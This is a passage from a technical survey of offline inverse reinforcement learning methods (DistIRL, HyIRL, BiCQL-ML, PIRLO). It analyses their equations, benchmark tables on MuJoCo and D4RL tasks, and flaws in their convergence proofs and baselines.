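where $F_E(z)$ and $F_\pi(z)$ are the probabilities that each return is at most $z$, and the bracket counts only positive differences. The integral is zero if the expert is at least as likely as the policy to exceed every possible threshold. DistIRL adjusts the reward distribution to make the integral small, and it trains the policy to maximise the average of its worst 5% of returns.

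DistIRL has no dynamics model and no penalty for missing data. It takes states from the demonstrations, samples actions from the current policy, and draws rewards for those actions from the reward network. If the policy gives an unseen action high probability in an expert state, the reward update can lower that action's reward. In states the expert never visited, nothing directly corrects the reward or the Q-function. The reward network's output is bounded, so its errors can't grow indefinitely, and a weak prior pulls rewards towards a standard normal distribution.

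Focusing on bad returns differs from being pessimistic about missing data. It discourages actions whose rewards vary a lot, but a network can predict a high reward with little variation for an action nobody tried. The prior might help by accident, because if an unseen action kept the prior's spread, the worst 5% of its one-step rewards would average about −2.1. Wu and colleagues do not test this.

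On ordinary D4RL tasks with medium-expert trajectories, the two methods come out about even once the data are comparable.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistIRL | 7779 | 3411 | 4570 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 11231 | 3347 | 4201 |
| Expert | 12175 | 3512 | 5384 |

According to a footnote, DistIRL reaches 11239 on HalfCheetah when it has as much data as offline ML-IRL. The leads on Hopper and Walker2d are well within the variation between seeds. The other baselines in that comparison are unreliable, because the HalfCheetah score listed for behaviour cloning, 623, matches the one Zeng and colleagues report for CLARE, and the score listed for ValueDICE matches the one they report for behaviour cloning. *BiCQL-ML* also reports D4RL results, but the baselines it names are behaviour cloning, DAC and ValueDICE, so it is unclear how its method compares with offline ML-IRL.

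Wu and colleagues found a much larger difference with cautious experts. They added rare, heavy penalties to the simulator's rewards, for example when HalfCheetah ran too fast, and trained experts to avoid bad outcomes. From ten demonstrations, DistIRL scored 3469 on HalfCheetah, close to the expert's 3540, while behaviour cloning scored 2828 and offline ML-IRL 826. They attribute offline ML-IRL's low score to its dynamics model, which was trained on data collected under the ordinary rewards and did not match the cautious expert's behaviour.

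If they are right, the uncertainty penalty on the expert's own actions would be largest in this situation. The scores are not enough to confirm that the reward was compensating for the penalty, because offline ML-IRL also assumes that the expert maximises average return. This expert did not, which could also explain the scores. Comparing the inferred rewards with the penalty on those ten demonstrations would help to separate the two explanations.

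## HyIRL: offline algorithms inside the reward-learning loop

Offline ML-IRL always trains its policy with MOPO, so its results don't show whether a better offline algorithm would improve reward learning. David Wu and colleagues tested this more directly in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their method, hybrid inverse reinforcement learning (HyIRL), accepts any pessimistic offline algorithm for the policy step, and they tried four. But HyIRL also collects new experience during training, so it isn't strictly offline reward learning.

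Wu and colleagues withdrew the preprint four days after posting it, "pending edits from other authors". The withdrawal notice doesn't mention an error, and the record lists no revised version.

### A reward player and a policy player

HyIRL treats reward learning as a game, much like the contest that IQ-Learn starts from but without the entropy term or the penalty on rewards. A reward player chooses $f$ and a policy player chooses $\pi$:

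$$\min_{\pi}\max_{f}\; J(\pi_E,f) - J(\pi,f),$$

where $J(\pi,f)$ is the expected discounted total of $f$ under policy $\pi$. If the class of rewards contains the true one, a policy that no reward in the class can tell apart from the expert must also match the expert under the true reward.

Training begins with a buffer of expert transitions and an arbitrary reward. In each iteration, the offline algorithm trains a policy on the buffer under the current reward. The reward player then picks the reward that most favours the expert over all the learner's policies so far. Finally, the learner runs its new policy in the environment and adds the resulting transitions to the buffer. The buffer stores no rewards, so the algorithm labels old transitions with the latest reward.

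The main baseline keeps the rest of the loop but replaces the offline algorithm with soft actor-critic (SAC), which has no pessimism about missing data.

### A spurious reward in a binary tree

Wu and colleagues motivate pessimism with a tree in which the agent goes left or right at every step. Only the leftmost leaf has a true reward, and the expert always goes left. Suppose the reward player puts +1 on the expert's leaf and another +1 on a random leaf elsewhere. The objective does not penalize the second +1, a reward extrapolation error, because it depends only on leaves that the expert or an earlier policy has reached.

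Going left would already earn as much as any other path. But an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm doesn't use the demonstrations when it searches for reward, so it may have to try every path, and with 20 steps there are 1,048,576 of them. If the learner finds the leaf with the spurious +1, the next reward update can move that +1 elsewhere.

Swamy (2026), in *Efficient Interactive Learning*, proves that the standard loop needs exponentially many interactions in the worst case. In some environments with $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and $T$ steps, it needs on the order of $|\mathcal{A}|^T$ interactions to get within half the maximum value of the expert's performance.

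Most of this search is unnecessary, because the policy player doesn't need the best policy for each candidate reward. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it is enough to do as well as the expert on average over the rewards that come up in training. For an undiscounted task of $H$ steps, the average policy $\bar\pi$ after $T$ rounds satisfies

$$J(\pi_E,r) - J(\bar\pi,r) \le \frac{\mathrm{Reg}_\pi(T)}{T} + H\,\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_f(T)}{T}.$$

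The first term is the policies' average shortfall against the expert under the chosen rewards. The second is how far the reward player fell short of the best fixed reward, and it shrinks to zero under standard update rules.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) avoids the search by starting training episodes from states in the demonstrations. A learner that starts one step above the leftmost leaf finds the reward almost immediately. Wu and colleagues object that a real robot cannot be reset to a state such as the middle of a backflip.

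A simpler approach is to put expert transitions in the learner's buffer. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) combined this with a change to the Q-function's targets and reached 70% of expert performance 2 to 18 times faster on four MuJoCo tasks. In the HyIRL paper's test, SAC with expert transitions reached 90% within 140 to 299 iterations on all four tasks. Without them, SAC reached 90% on only one task before training ended.

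### Why the pessimism belongs in the Q-function

The learner still has to search the tree even when it has expert transitions. If the reward player finds a perfectly cautious reward, high along the left-hand path and low everywhere else, the learner's Q-value for "right" at the root is still a guess about half the tree. An ordinary algorithm lowers that value only after trying the paths there. Wu and colleagues call relying on a cautious reward "pessimism in the wrong space" and argue for making the Q-function pessimistic instead.

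Their objection applies less to CLARE, although its reward is pessimistic. CLARE searches inside a dynamics model, where a wasted path uses computing time but no real experience.

They borrow their definition of a pessimistic Q-function from *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which formulates offline reinforcement learning as a Stackelberg game. In such a game, a leader moves first, knowing how a follower will respond. The policy leads and the Q-function follows:

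$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat Q(s,\pi(s)) - \hat Q(s,a)\big],$$

$$\hat Q \in \arg\min_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,\pi(s)) - Q(s,a)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big((Q-\mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q)(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q$ is the Bellman target for $\pi$ under the current reward. The first term pushes Q-values for the policy's actions as low as possible relative to those for the actions in the data, while the Bellman term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps Q consistent with the recorded transitions. With expert data and no Bellman term, this is SPOIL's game between critic and policy.

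In the tree, the demonstrations never contain "right", so the Bellman term does not constrain its value. If the policy gives "right" any probability, training the Q-function lowers that value to the minimum, which is $-1/(1-\gamma)$ if rewards are no lower than −1. The best policy therefore always goes left, without exploring.

Wu and colleagues say that every approach they consider would give "right" this minimum value. That is too strong for IQL, which never evaluates unseen actions, so nothing in its training lowers their Q-values. IQL stays near the data because it trains its policy by copying recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones.

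*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of the theory, gives a more general argument. Without pessimism, the usual guarantees require data that cover every candidate policy, whereas a pessimistic learner can compete with any single policy that the data cover well. Expert transitions in the buffer cover the expert's policy, which is the only one the game requires the learner to match.

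### Four offline algorithms on MuJoCo

The experiments tested CQL, IQL, AWAC and LB-SAC inside the reward-learning loop. AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic) gives more weight to recorded actions with high estimated values, much as IQL does. LB-SAC adds an ensemble of Q-networks to SAC and trains with large batches. Each learner had about 64 expert demonstrations from D4RL.

Wu and colleagues counted the iterations each learner needed to reach 90% of expert performance and stay there for five consecutive iterations. They compared these counts with each algorithm's count in ordinary offline reinforcement learning on D4RL's medium-expert datasets. Six of the 16 offline results, for CQL and IQL on every task except Ant, come from the logs of CORL, the code library they built on, rather than their own runs. The table gives the offline count first and the count inside the reward-learning loop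 second, averaged over three or four seeds. Lower counts are better.

| Algorithm | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (baseline) | – / 148 | – / 92 | – / 597 | – / 113 |
| CQL | 54 / 99 | 110 / 48 | 14 / 107 | 16 / 52 |
| IQL | 65 / 78 | 128 / 180 | 18 / 6 | 8 / 16 |
| AWAC | 104 / 141 | 24 / 12 | 44 / 22 | 8 / 16 |
| LB-SAC | 23 / 25 | 28 / 150 | 34 / 34 | 15 / 26 |

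The offline algorithms needed fewer iterations than SAC in 14 of 16 cases, although AWAC's lead on Hopper is well within the margin of error. Both exceptions were on HalfCheetah, where IQL needed 180 iterations and LB-SAC 150, compared with 92 for SAC. CQL needed only 48. HalfCheetah was SAC's fastest task, so there was less room for improvement. On Walker2d, SAC's slowest task, even the slowest offline algorithm needed less than a fifth as many iterations as SAC.

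Tuning may account for some of the advantage. Wu and colleagues adjusted the offline algorithms' learning rates for each task until training converged, while SAC used the same rates on all four tasks. AWAC converged only when the learner collected its data without random variation in its actions.

Cloning is a more serious alternative explanation. In the first iteration the buffer contains only expert data, so a pessimistic enough algorithm will copy the expert under almost any reward. Ren and colleagues, who also used 64 demonstrations, note that plain behaviour cloning can match the expert on these tasks with that much data, and they added random actions to make the problem harder. Wu and colleagues' main comparison has no added noise and no cloning baseline. The learned reward may therefore explain very little of IQL's six-iteration result on Walker2d.

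### The correlation of 0.61

Across the table, an algorithm's offline count and its count inside the loop correlate at 0.61. Wu and colleagues take this as support for the link between the two problems, and expect that better offline algorithms will probably improve reward learning too.

The correlation is based on 16 points, from four algorithms on four tasks. Even if the points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.85. Removing a single point, IQL on HalfCheetah, lowers the correlation to 0.42.

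The points aren't independent, because some tasks are slow for almost every algorithm. HalfCheetah has the highest average count in both settings, followed by Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. After subtracting each task's average, the correlation is 0.41. Within single tasks, which have only four points each, the correlation ranges from −0.49 on Walker2d to 0.94 on Hopper.

The table is more encouraging than these figures for someone choosing an algorithm. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the algorithm that was fastest offline was also fastest inside the loop, and on Ant, IQL and AWAC tied for fastest in both settings. On Walker2d, CQL was fastest offline but the slowest of the four inside the loop.

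### AntMaze and sudden shakes

Two further tests do include behaviour cloning. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a goal. On the small U-shaped version, HyIRL with CQL reached 97% of expert performance, compared with 74% for behaviour cloning and 21% for SAC. SAC had the same expert transitions in its buffer, so its comparison with CQL is the paper's best evidence that pessimism reduces exploration.

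In the other test, HalfCheetah had a 1% chance at each step of taking a random action instead of the intended one, which Wu and colleagues call a "sudden shake". At their best points in training, HyIRL with CQL reached 107% of expert performance, SAC 100% and cloning 78%. HyIRL with CQL could evidently recover from mistakes, despite the worry that an offline algorithm would copy the expert too closely to do so. But SAC recovered almost as well, so the robustness probably came from the new experience that both learners collected.

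### What new experience corrects

That new experience can correct an inflated Q-value or reward for an unseen action, so it also limits what we can learn from HyIRL about fixed datasets. Yue and colleagues' fully offline loop allowed no such correction, and COMBO failed there on almost every task.

Pessimism also makes these corrections rarer. In the tree, a learner that always goes left never reaches the leaf with the spurious +1, so the reward player gets no signal to remove it. The reward stays wrong even though the policy is right, and an ordinary agent later trained on that reward could head for the wrong leaf.

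The experiments would not detect this, because they measure only the policy's performance and never compare the inferred reward with the true one. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a policy can perform well even when its reward is wrong. On many benchmark datasets, offline algorithms learned good policies from rewards that were zero everywhere or the negatives of the true ones, because pessimism kept the agent near sensible data. HyIRL's rewards also depend only on the state, so all actions in a state have the same reward, and the reward of an unseen action can't be checked separately.

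*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) measures reward accuracy more directly. Its fully offline method trains each component once, in sequence, without alternating between reward and policy. The paper correlates recovered and true rewards on the same state-action samples and, in two of the environments, trains a new SAC agent on the recovered reward. Applied to HyIRL, either test would show whether the choice of offline algorithm affects the reward as well as the policy.

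Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, address a related problem in model-based imitation. They argue that when a conservative policy also collects the data, it avoids uncertain regions near the expert's path, where a disturbed robot would need to be able to recover. Their method, RECON, keeps a conservative main policy and adds an explorer. The explorer earns a bonus for reaching uncertain states from which the main policy could return to expert-like behaviour. It acts in short bursts for 150 steps of a 500-step episode, and only the main policy is used after training. They report consistent gains in performance and efficiency on locomotion, navigation and manipulation tasks.

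### Mixing data without explicit pessimism

*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared within days of the HyIRL preprint and shares four of its five authors, moves away from pessimistic Q-functions. It calls explicit pessimism potentially "brittle in practice and intractable in theory". Ren and colleagues instead train on a mixture of expert and learner data and rely on new experience to correct overestimates. Swamy's 2026 thesis repeats this position.

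The model-free version, HyPE, fits its Q-function to the mixture. The model-based version, HyPER, fits a dynamics model to the same mixture and restarts simulated episodes from expert states, which avoids having to reset a real robot. On MuJoCo tasks with random actions added, both reached expert performance faster than IQ-Learn, behavioral cloning and the method that resets to expert states.

On a larger AntMaze, all the earlier interactive methods scored zero. HyPE made some progress but did not match cloning until Ren and colleagues added resets. Without real resets, HyPER beat cloning using about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets needed to match it.

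These results don't show that explicit pessimism is unnecessary, because HyIRL is not among the baselines. Ren and colleagues also optimised the policy on AntMaze, their hardest task, with TD3+BC, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm that is conservative about the policy instead of the Q-function. It adds a cloning term to keep the policy near recorded actions.

*Efficient Imitation Learning with Conservative World Models* keeps the pessimism, subtracting a penalty for disagreement within an ensemble of dynamics models while the learner continues to collect experience. It achieved the best results at the time on an image-based simulated kitchen task, with only ten demonstrations.

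### Experts the learner cannot copy

Wu and colleagues doubt that pessimism is right when the learner can't reproduce the expert's policy. A robot with fewer joints than its human demonstrator may have to reach the same goal by another route, and a pessimistic Q-function gives that route a low value because no demonstration contains it.

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, built a case of this kind by blocking the expert's route through an AntMaze. The learner had the expert's demonstrations and extra data from a policy that took an open route. Among the interactive methods tested, only the one that started training episodes from states on the open route solved the maze. Starting them from the expert's states did not work.

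The extra data affected only where episodes started. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues kept this data out of the reward update because the reward player would otherwise have learned to reward mediocre behaviour. They did not test pessimistic Q-functions, but an algorithm that penalises everything off the expert's route would probably have kept returning to the blocked corridor. Adding the open-route data to HyIRL's buffer might prevent this, because the Q-function would then be trained on the alternative route.

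## BiCQL-ML: Conservative Q-Learning applied directly to reward inference

*BiCQL-ML*, which Junsung Park released in November 2025, infers its reward from fixed data alone, so it cannot detect an overrated action by trying it, as HyIRL's learner can. It trains a Q-function with CQL under the current reward, computes a new reward from that Q-function, and repeats. It needs neither a dynamics model nor an explicit policy, so it is simpler than CLARE or offline ML-IRL.

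Park adds CQL to guard against overrated actions, but its conservative penalty is also the only term in the resulting loop that makes the reward depend on which actions the demonstrator preferred.

### The two losses

The Q-step holds the reward $r_\theta$ fixed and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - r_\theta(s,a) - \gamma \bar V(s')\big)^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[V(s) - Q(s,a)\big].$$

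This is the CQL loss with an inferred reward in place of the recorded one. $\bar V$ is the soft value from a delayed copy of the Q-network, which keeps the targets steady.

The reward step then holds $Q$ fixed and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_\theta(s,a) - [\,Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\,]\big)^2\Big].$$

The paper's equation averages this loss over the whole dataset, but its pseudocode uses only the expert's transitions.

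Park's stated goal is maximum likelihood, as in offline ML-IRL. The log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[Q(s,a) - \log\sum_b \exp Q(s,b)\Big],$$

and the reward parameters $\theta$ appear nowhere in it. They affect the likelihood only through the Q-function that CQL would learn from a given reward. Once $Q$ is held fixed, changing $\theta$ changes nothing, so the gradient is exactly zero. A useful gradient would have to track how the trained Q-function responds to a change in the reward. Offline ML-IRL does this by comparing the expert's path with a simulated one, which is why it needs a dynamics model and a policy.

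Park recognises the problem and uses the regression instead. He calls its target a "soft advantage", although an advantage is normally $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ and this target is the inverse soft Bellman formula. He also argues that the regression favours the actions the expert prefers, but it can't do that by itself because it copies whatever reward the Q-function implies.

BiCQL-ML's regression has a precedent in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, where Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013) trained a classifier to predict the expert's action and then fitted a reward by regression. As *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* explains, their method treats the classifier's scores as Q-values and reverses the Bellman equation. BiCQL-ML does this repeatedly, rather than once as Klein and colleagues did.

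### What one round does to the reward

Park's paper does not work out what happens to a reward in one round of the loop. The algebra is short if the values are tabular, each step runs to completion, and both steps use the same data.

Without the penalty, the Q-step finds the Q-function that satisfies $Q = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, and the reward step subtracts $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ from it to recover $r$. Every reward is therefore a fixed point, including the network's random initial reward, and the demonstrations don't determine which one is learned.

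With the penalty, setting the derivative of the Q-loss to zero gives an extra term, which the reward step passes on:

$$r_{\text{new}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{\pi_Q(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_Q$ is the softmax policy after the Q-step and $\hat\pi_\beta$ is the frequency of each action in the data. The reward rises for actions that are more frequent in the data than under $\pi_Q$ and falls for those that are less frequent. It stops changing when $\pi_Q$ matches $\hat\pi_\beta$. The behaviour cloning likelihood is highest at the same point, because the penalty is the behaviour cloning loss.

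For example, in state B of the two-state world, the expert leaps on 1.8% of visits, so the correct reward gap between stopping and leaping is 4. The table gives the inferred gap after each round, starting from rewards of zero.

| Penalty weight α | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.86 | 2.28 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 3.43 | 3.73 | 4 |
| 10 | 3.68 | 3.97 | 4.00 | 4 |

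In BiCQL-ML, the weight on the conservative penalty affects how fast the loop learns but not its final result. In ordinary CQL, a larger weight makes the final Q-function more pessimistic. In BiCQL-ML, the reward step absorbs each round's penalty into the reward, and the next round starts from that updated reward.

Matching the data's frequencies still leaves one free number per state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write all the rewards that explain a policy as

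$$r(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')],$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. All of these rewards are fixed points of BiCQL-ML. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards can also change freely wherever the optimal policy never goes.

The starting reward determines which reward the loop reaches. The changes to the rewards in a state, weighted by the data's frequencies, add up to zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so each state's weighted average reward keeps its starting value. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that fixing a weighted average of the rewards in every state makes the reward unique, and recommends choosing that average from domain knowledge. In BiCQL-ML, that average comes from the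 network's initial weights.

When the rewards start at zero, the loop ends with rewards of 0.07 for "stop" and −3.93 for "leap", just as IQ-Learn does with a very light reward penalty. If the reward for "go" started at 5, it would stay at 5, because "go" is the only action in its state.

One round of cloning would have been enough to find a fixed point, because setting $v$ to zero in the formula gives $r = \log\pi$, which can be computed directly from a cloned policy.

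### Reward class and data

The result without a penalty holds for any class of rewards if the Q-function is flexible enough. Matching the data's frequencies also requires a flexible reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the loop stops when the softmax policy and the recorded actions have the same average features in the dataset's states. Maximum likelihood compares features along whole paths, so it also accounts for the later states an action leads to.

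In the extreme case of a reward that depends only on the state, the reward step averages the changes over a state's recorded actions. That average is zero, so the reward would never change, even with the penalty. BiCQL-ML therefore could not learn such a reward from this signal, although many methods, including HyIRL, use them.

Random transitions do no harm as long as both steps use the same data. Each step fits its function to targets based on single next states, and if the functions are tables, both steps average those targets in the same way. But the pseudocode trains $Q$ on all the data and the reward only on the expert's part. Suppose an action leads to one of two states whose soft values differ by 2. In the full dataset the two states follow equally often, while in the expert's part the better state happens to follow 60% of the time. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward step subtracts 0.18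 more than the Q-step added, so the inferred reward falls by 0.18 every round. If that action is the only one recorded in its state, the penalty does nothing to stop the fall.

Diverse data cause a larger error because the penalty makes the Q-function partly imitate the mix of policies that produced the data, and the loop then infers a reward that explains this mix. If half of the visits to B come from a policy that picks actions at random, leaps make up 26% of the data there, and the inferred gap shrinks from 4 to 1.05. Restricting the penalty to expert data would solve this, but training the reward only on the expert's transitions doesn't, because their targets come from a Q-function that has already imitated the mix.

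### The reward of an unseen action

Suppose the data contain no leaps. The penalty keeps lowering the Q-value of "leap", but the reward step fits only recorded state-action pairs. If the rewards are stored in a table, the reward of "leap" therefore keeps its starting value. If each Q-step also runs until leaping has almost no probability, the reward of "stop" hardly changes either. If both rewards start at zero, they end near zero, and a new agent trained on them would leap half the time, even though the Q-function gives "leap" a much lower value than "stop".

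Shorter Q-steps change the outcome. If the two steps alternate after every small update, the reward of "stop" rises exactly as fast as the Q-value of "leap" falls. The demonstrated action then ends up with the higher reward, and the size of the gap depends on the training schedule.

A reward network has to extrapolate from the recorded pairs to assign a reward to "leap". With expert data only, every training example is an action the expert chose, so the network has no examples of low-reward actions. Klein and colleagues faced a similar difficulty and needed heuristics to get good results from expert transitions alone.

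Reading the reward directly off a cloned policy keeps more of the information. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, clone the expert and use

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \alpha\big(\log\pi(a\mid s) - \log p(a\mid s)\big),$$

where $p$ is a uniform policy and $\alpha$ is a temperature. In the ideal case this reward is positive for demonstrated actions, negative for unseen actions in familiar states, and zero in unfamiliar states. An agent that strays therefore has a reason to return to the demonstrations.

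Watson and colleagues found that, away from the data, ordinary policy networks typically collapse to the limits of the action range, which would give those extreme actions a high reward. A network with periodic features in a wide final layer stays closer to the uniform policy there. They also found it useful to keep correcting the reward on data from the new agent, so that the agent could not exploit the remaining errors. BiCQL-ML has no such correction because it fixes its reward before the new agent starts. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts Watson and colleagues' approach to harder tasks.

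### The convergence theorem

Park proves that BiCQL-ML converges to a unique reward, but assumes most of the conclusion. Park assumes that the Q-function changes by at most $L_Q$ times any change in the reward parameters, that the new reward parameters change by at most $L_{ML}$ times any change in the Q-function, and that $L_Q L_{ML} < 1$. Each round is then a contraction, which means it brings any two starting rewards closer together, and a contraction always has exactly one fixed point.

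The loop is not a contraction for a flexible reward. Without the penalty, each round leaves the distance between two rewards unchanged. With the penalty, every reward of the form that Cao and colleagues give is a fixed point, so two such rewards never get closer. The product of the two constants must therefore be at least 1. A restricted reward class could have a single fixed point once the penalty is included, but Park does not show that the networks in the experiments define such a class.

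The theorem also describes a different algorithm from BiCQL-ML, which uses a regression for its reward step. The theorem's reward step picks the parameters that maximise the likelihood for a fixed Q-function. By Park's own calculation, that likelihood does not depend on the parameters, so every choice is a maximiser and the step is undefined.

Lemma 2 states that the expert's action has the highest Q-value in every state the expert visits, but its proof conflicts with the paper's own assumptions. The proof sets the gradient of the log-probability of one recorded action to zero, which requires that action to have probability 1. The paper assumes a softmax expert, which gives every action some probability. The gradient averaged over such an expert's choices is zero when the learned probabilities equal the expert's. In B, that means leaping 1.8% of the time, with a Q-value 4 below that of stopping.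 Lemma 2 would require the two Q-values to be equal, because the expert sometimes leaps and sometimes stops.

According to Theorem 2, which builds on the lemma, no policy has a higher return than the expert's under the learned reward. This is false in B even under the true reward, because the expert's return averages 0.93 and a policy that always stops gets 1. The expert's policy is the best only when the return includes the entropy bonus.

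That weaker claim is the one in the paper's abstract, and the fixed-point analysis supports it in the tabular case. If the loop converges and the expert's data include every action, the expert's policy is soft-optimal for the final reward. Using the logarithm of the cloned expert policy as the reward gives the same guarantee.

### Four MuJoCo tasks

Park tested BiCQL-ML on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, with one or ten expert trajectories from the GAIL project. He then held the learned reward fixed and trained a new SAC agent on it in the simulator. Park also reports using D4RL datasets, but the comparisons he describes all use the GAIL trajectories.

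The baselines were behaviour cloning, DAC and ValueDICE. DAC is an adversarial method that trains its classifier on stored experience. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2019) introduced ValueDICE, which trains a policy to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its occupancy measure and the expert's. A change of variables lets ValueDICE estimate that divergence from expert transitions and starting states, without learning a separate reward.

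With one trajectory, BiCQL-ML had the highest return on three of the four tasks, and ValueDICE was slightly ahead on HalfCheetah. With ten trajectories, BiCQL-ML matched or beat every baseline on all four tasks, although ValueDICE was close on HalfCheetah and Hopper. The paper shows these results only as learning curves.

Park suggests that ValueDICE did well on HalfCheetah because its dynamics are simpler. Another possible reason is that HalfCheetah is the only one of the four tasks where a fall doesn't end the episode. On the other three, a reward that is positive almost everywhere gives the agent more return the longer it stays upright, even if it provides little information about how to move. Staying upright would not produce an expert's return, but it could speed up early training.

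The behaviour cloning baseline looks weak. It failed on every task with one trajectory and was still well behind with ten. Kostrikov and colleagues used demonstrations from the same source and found that cloning matched the expert with ten trajectories. In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) nearly matched the expert with one complete trajectory by adding weight decay, a small penalty on the network's weights. They point out that these tasks have almost deterministic transitions and similar starting positions, so a cloned policy rarely leaves the expert's path.

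Cloning does much worse when the demonstrations keep only every twentieth step, and Park does not say whether the trajectories were complete. They probably were, because ValueDICE was more reliable than DAC in Park's results, whereas Li and colleagues found that on thinned demonstrations ValueDICE failed and DAC still worked. A cloned policy with weight decay should therefore have come close to the expert.

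Li and colleagues also trace ValueDICE's offline advantage over cloning to a regulariser in its code. ValueDICE performed poorly without it. Its lead over an unregularised cloned policy is therefore little evidence that matching occupancy measures helps.

The comparison leaves out the methods most similar to BiCQL-ML. IQ-Learn has nearly the same loss, and CLARE and offline ML-IRL also try to control rewards outside the data. Park criticises offline ML-IRL as complex and hard to scale but reports no experiments with it.

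Training a new agent online tests the reward outside the demonstrations, but it doesn't show whether the reward would work with fixed data. The same is true of Yue and colleagues' similar test of CLARE. Watson and colleagues tested rewards from cloned policies in both settings. Their method closely matched the best baselines online, but with few demonstrations, none of the methods, including theirs, solved the offline versions of the tasks.

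The paper also claims better "reward alignment" than earlier methods, but it measures only returns and never compares the inferred reward with the simulator's. Returns in an unchanged simulator are a poor substitute for that comparison. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that all rewards that explain a fully stochastic expert give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. A test in a changed environment could distinguish those rewards.

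### Testing whether conservatism causes the gain

Park reports no results for different penalty weights, though the obvious experiment would be to compare several weights with zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 to 10 as the usual range for the weight in CQL and also mentions schemes that adjust it during training.

If the experiment set the weight to zero, the reward would stay close to its random starting point and the new agent would presumably fail, which would only confirm that the loop needs a cloning signal. Among positive weights, a larger one might give better results only because it speeds up learning, so each run would have to continue until the reward stopped changing.

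A better experiment would separate the penalty's two roles. The Q-loss would contain a fixed-weight cloning likelihood on expert data and a second penalty that only lowers the Q-values of unseen actions, including in states from diverse data. Increasing the second weight from zero would isolate the effect of conservatism. The experiment should measure both the new agent's return and the error of the inferred reward on withheld actions, which the simulator can score. Repeating the same SAC training with a reward derived from a cloned policy would show whether the loop adds anything to cloning.

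If conservatism causes the gain, the reward error on withheld actions should fall and the return should rise as the second weight increases. The tabular analysis predicts no effect. Lowering the Q-values of unseen actions changes $V(s')$, but the Q-step adds that change to $Q(s,a)$ and the reward step subtracts it, so the rewards of recorded actions don't change. The rewards of unseen actions don't change either, because the reward step never fits them. Any improvement would have to come from how neural networks generalise, or from steps that stop before they finish.

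## PIRLO and DCPPO: what pessimism can guarantee

BiCQL-ML returns one of the many rewards that fit the data, and the network's starting weights partly determine which one. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) introduces PIRLO, which instead returns the whole set of rewards that could explain the expert. PIRLO uses pessimism to avoid false claims about which rewards belong to the set. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2023) introduces DCPPO, which estimates a single reward and uses pessimism only afterwards, to plan a good policy. Both papers prove guarantees for their use of pessimism, but neither proof determines the reward of an action that nobody took.

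### The feasible reward set

Lazzati and colleagues consider episodes of $H$ steps without discounting. Their expert is deterministic and exactly optimal, so in state B of the two-state world it would always stop, whereas the softmax expert leaps on 1.8% of visits. If $J(\pi;r)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, the feasible reward set contains every reward under which no policy beats the expert:

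$$\mathcal{R} = \big\{\, r : J(\pi^{E};r) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi;r) \,\big\}.$$

Earlier work used a stricter definition that required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, including states the expert never reaches. This requirement is too strict for a fixed dataset. If the data miss at least one state at every step of the episode, the only rewards guaranteed to meet it are almost constant. After the first step, they give every expert action at the same step the same reward.

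Even the newer definition compares the expert with policies that take untried actions, and the data do not show where those actions lead. Two environments that differ only in the outcome of one state-action pair absent from the dataset generate identical data, however many episodes the learner collects, but they can have different feasible sets. Lazzati and colleagues use this argument to prove that no algorithm can learn the feasible set exactly when coverage is partial and some policy could reach a state missing from the data.

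They therefore bracket it. A transition model $p'$ is compatible with the data if it agrees with the true dynamics at every pair the data cover. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that are feasible under every compatible model, and the super-feasible set contains those that are feasible under at least one:

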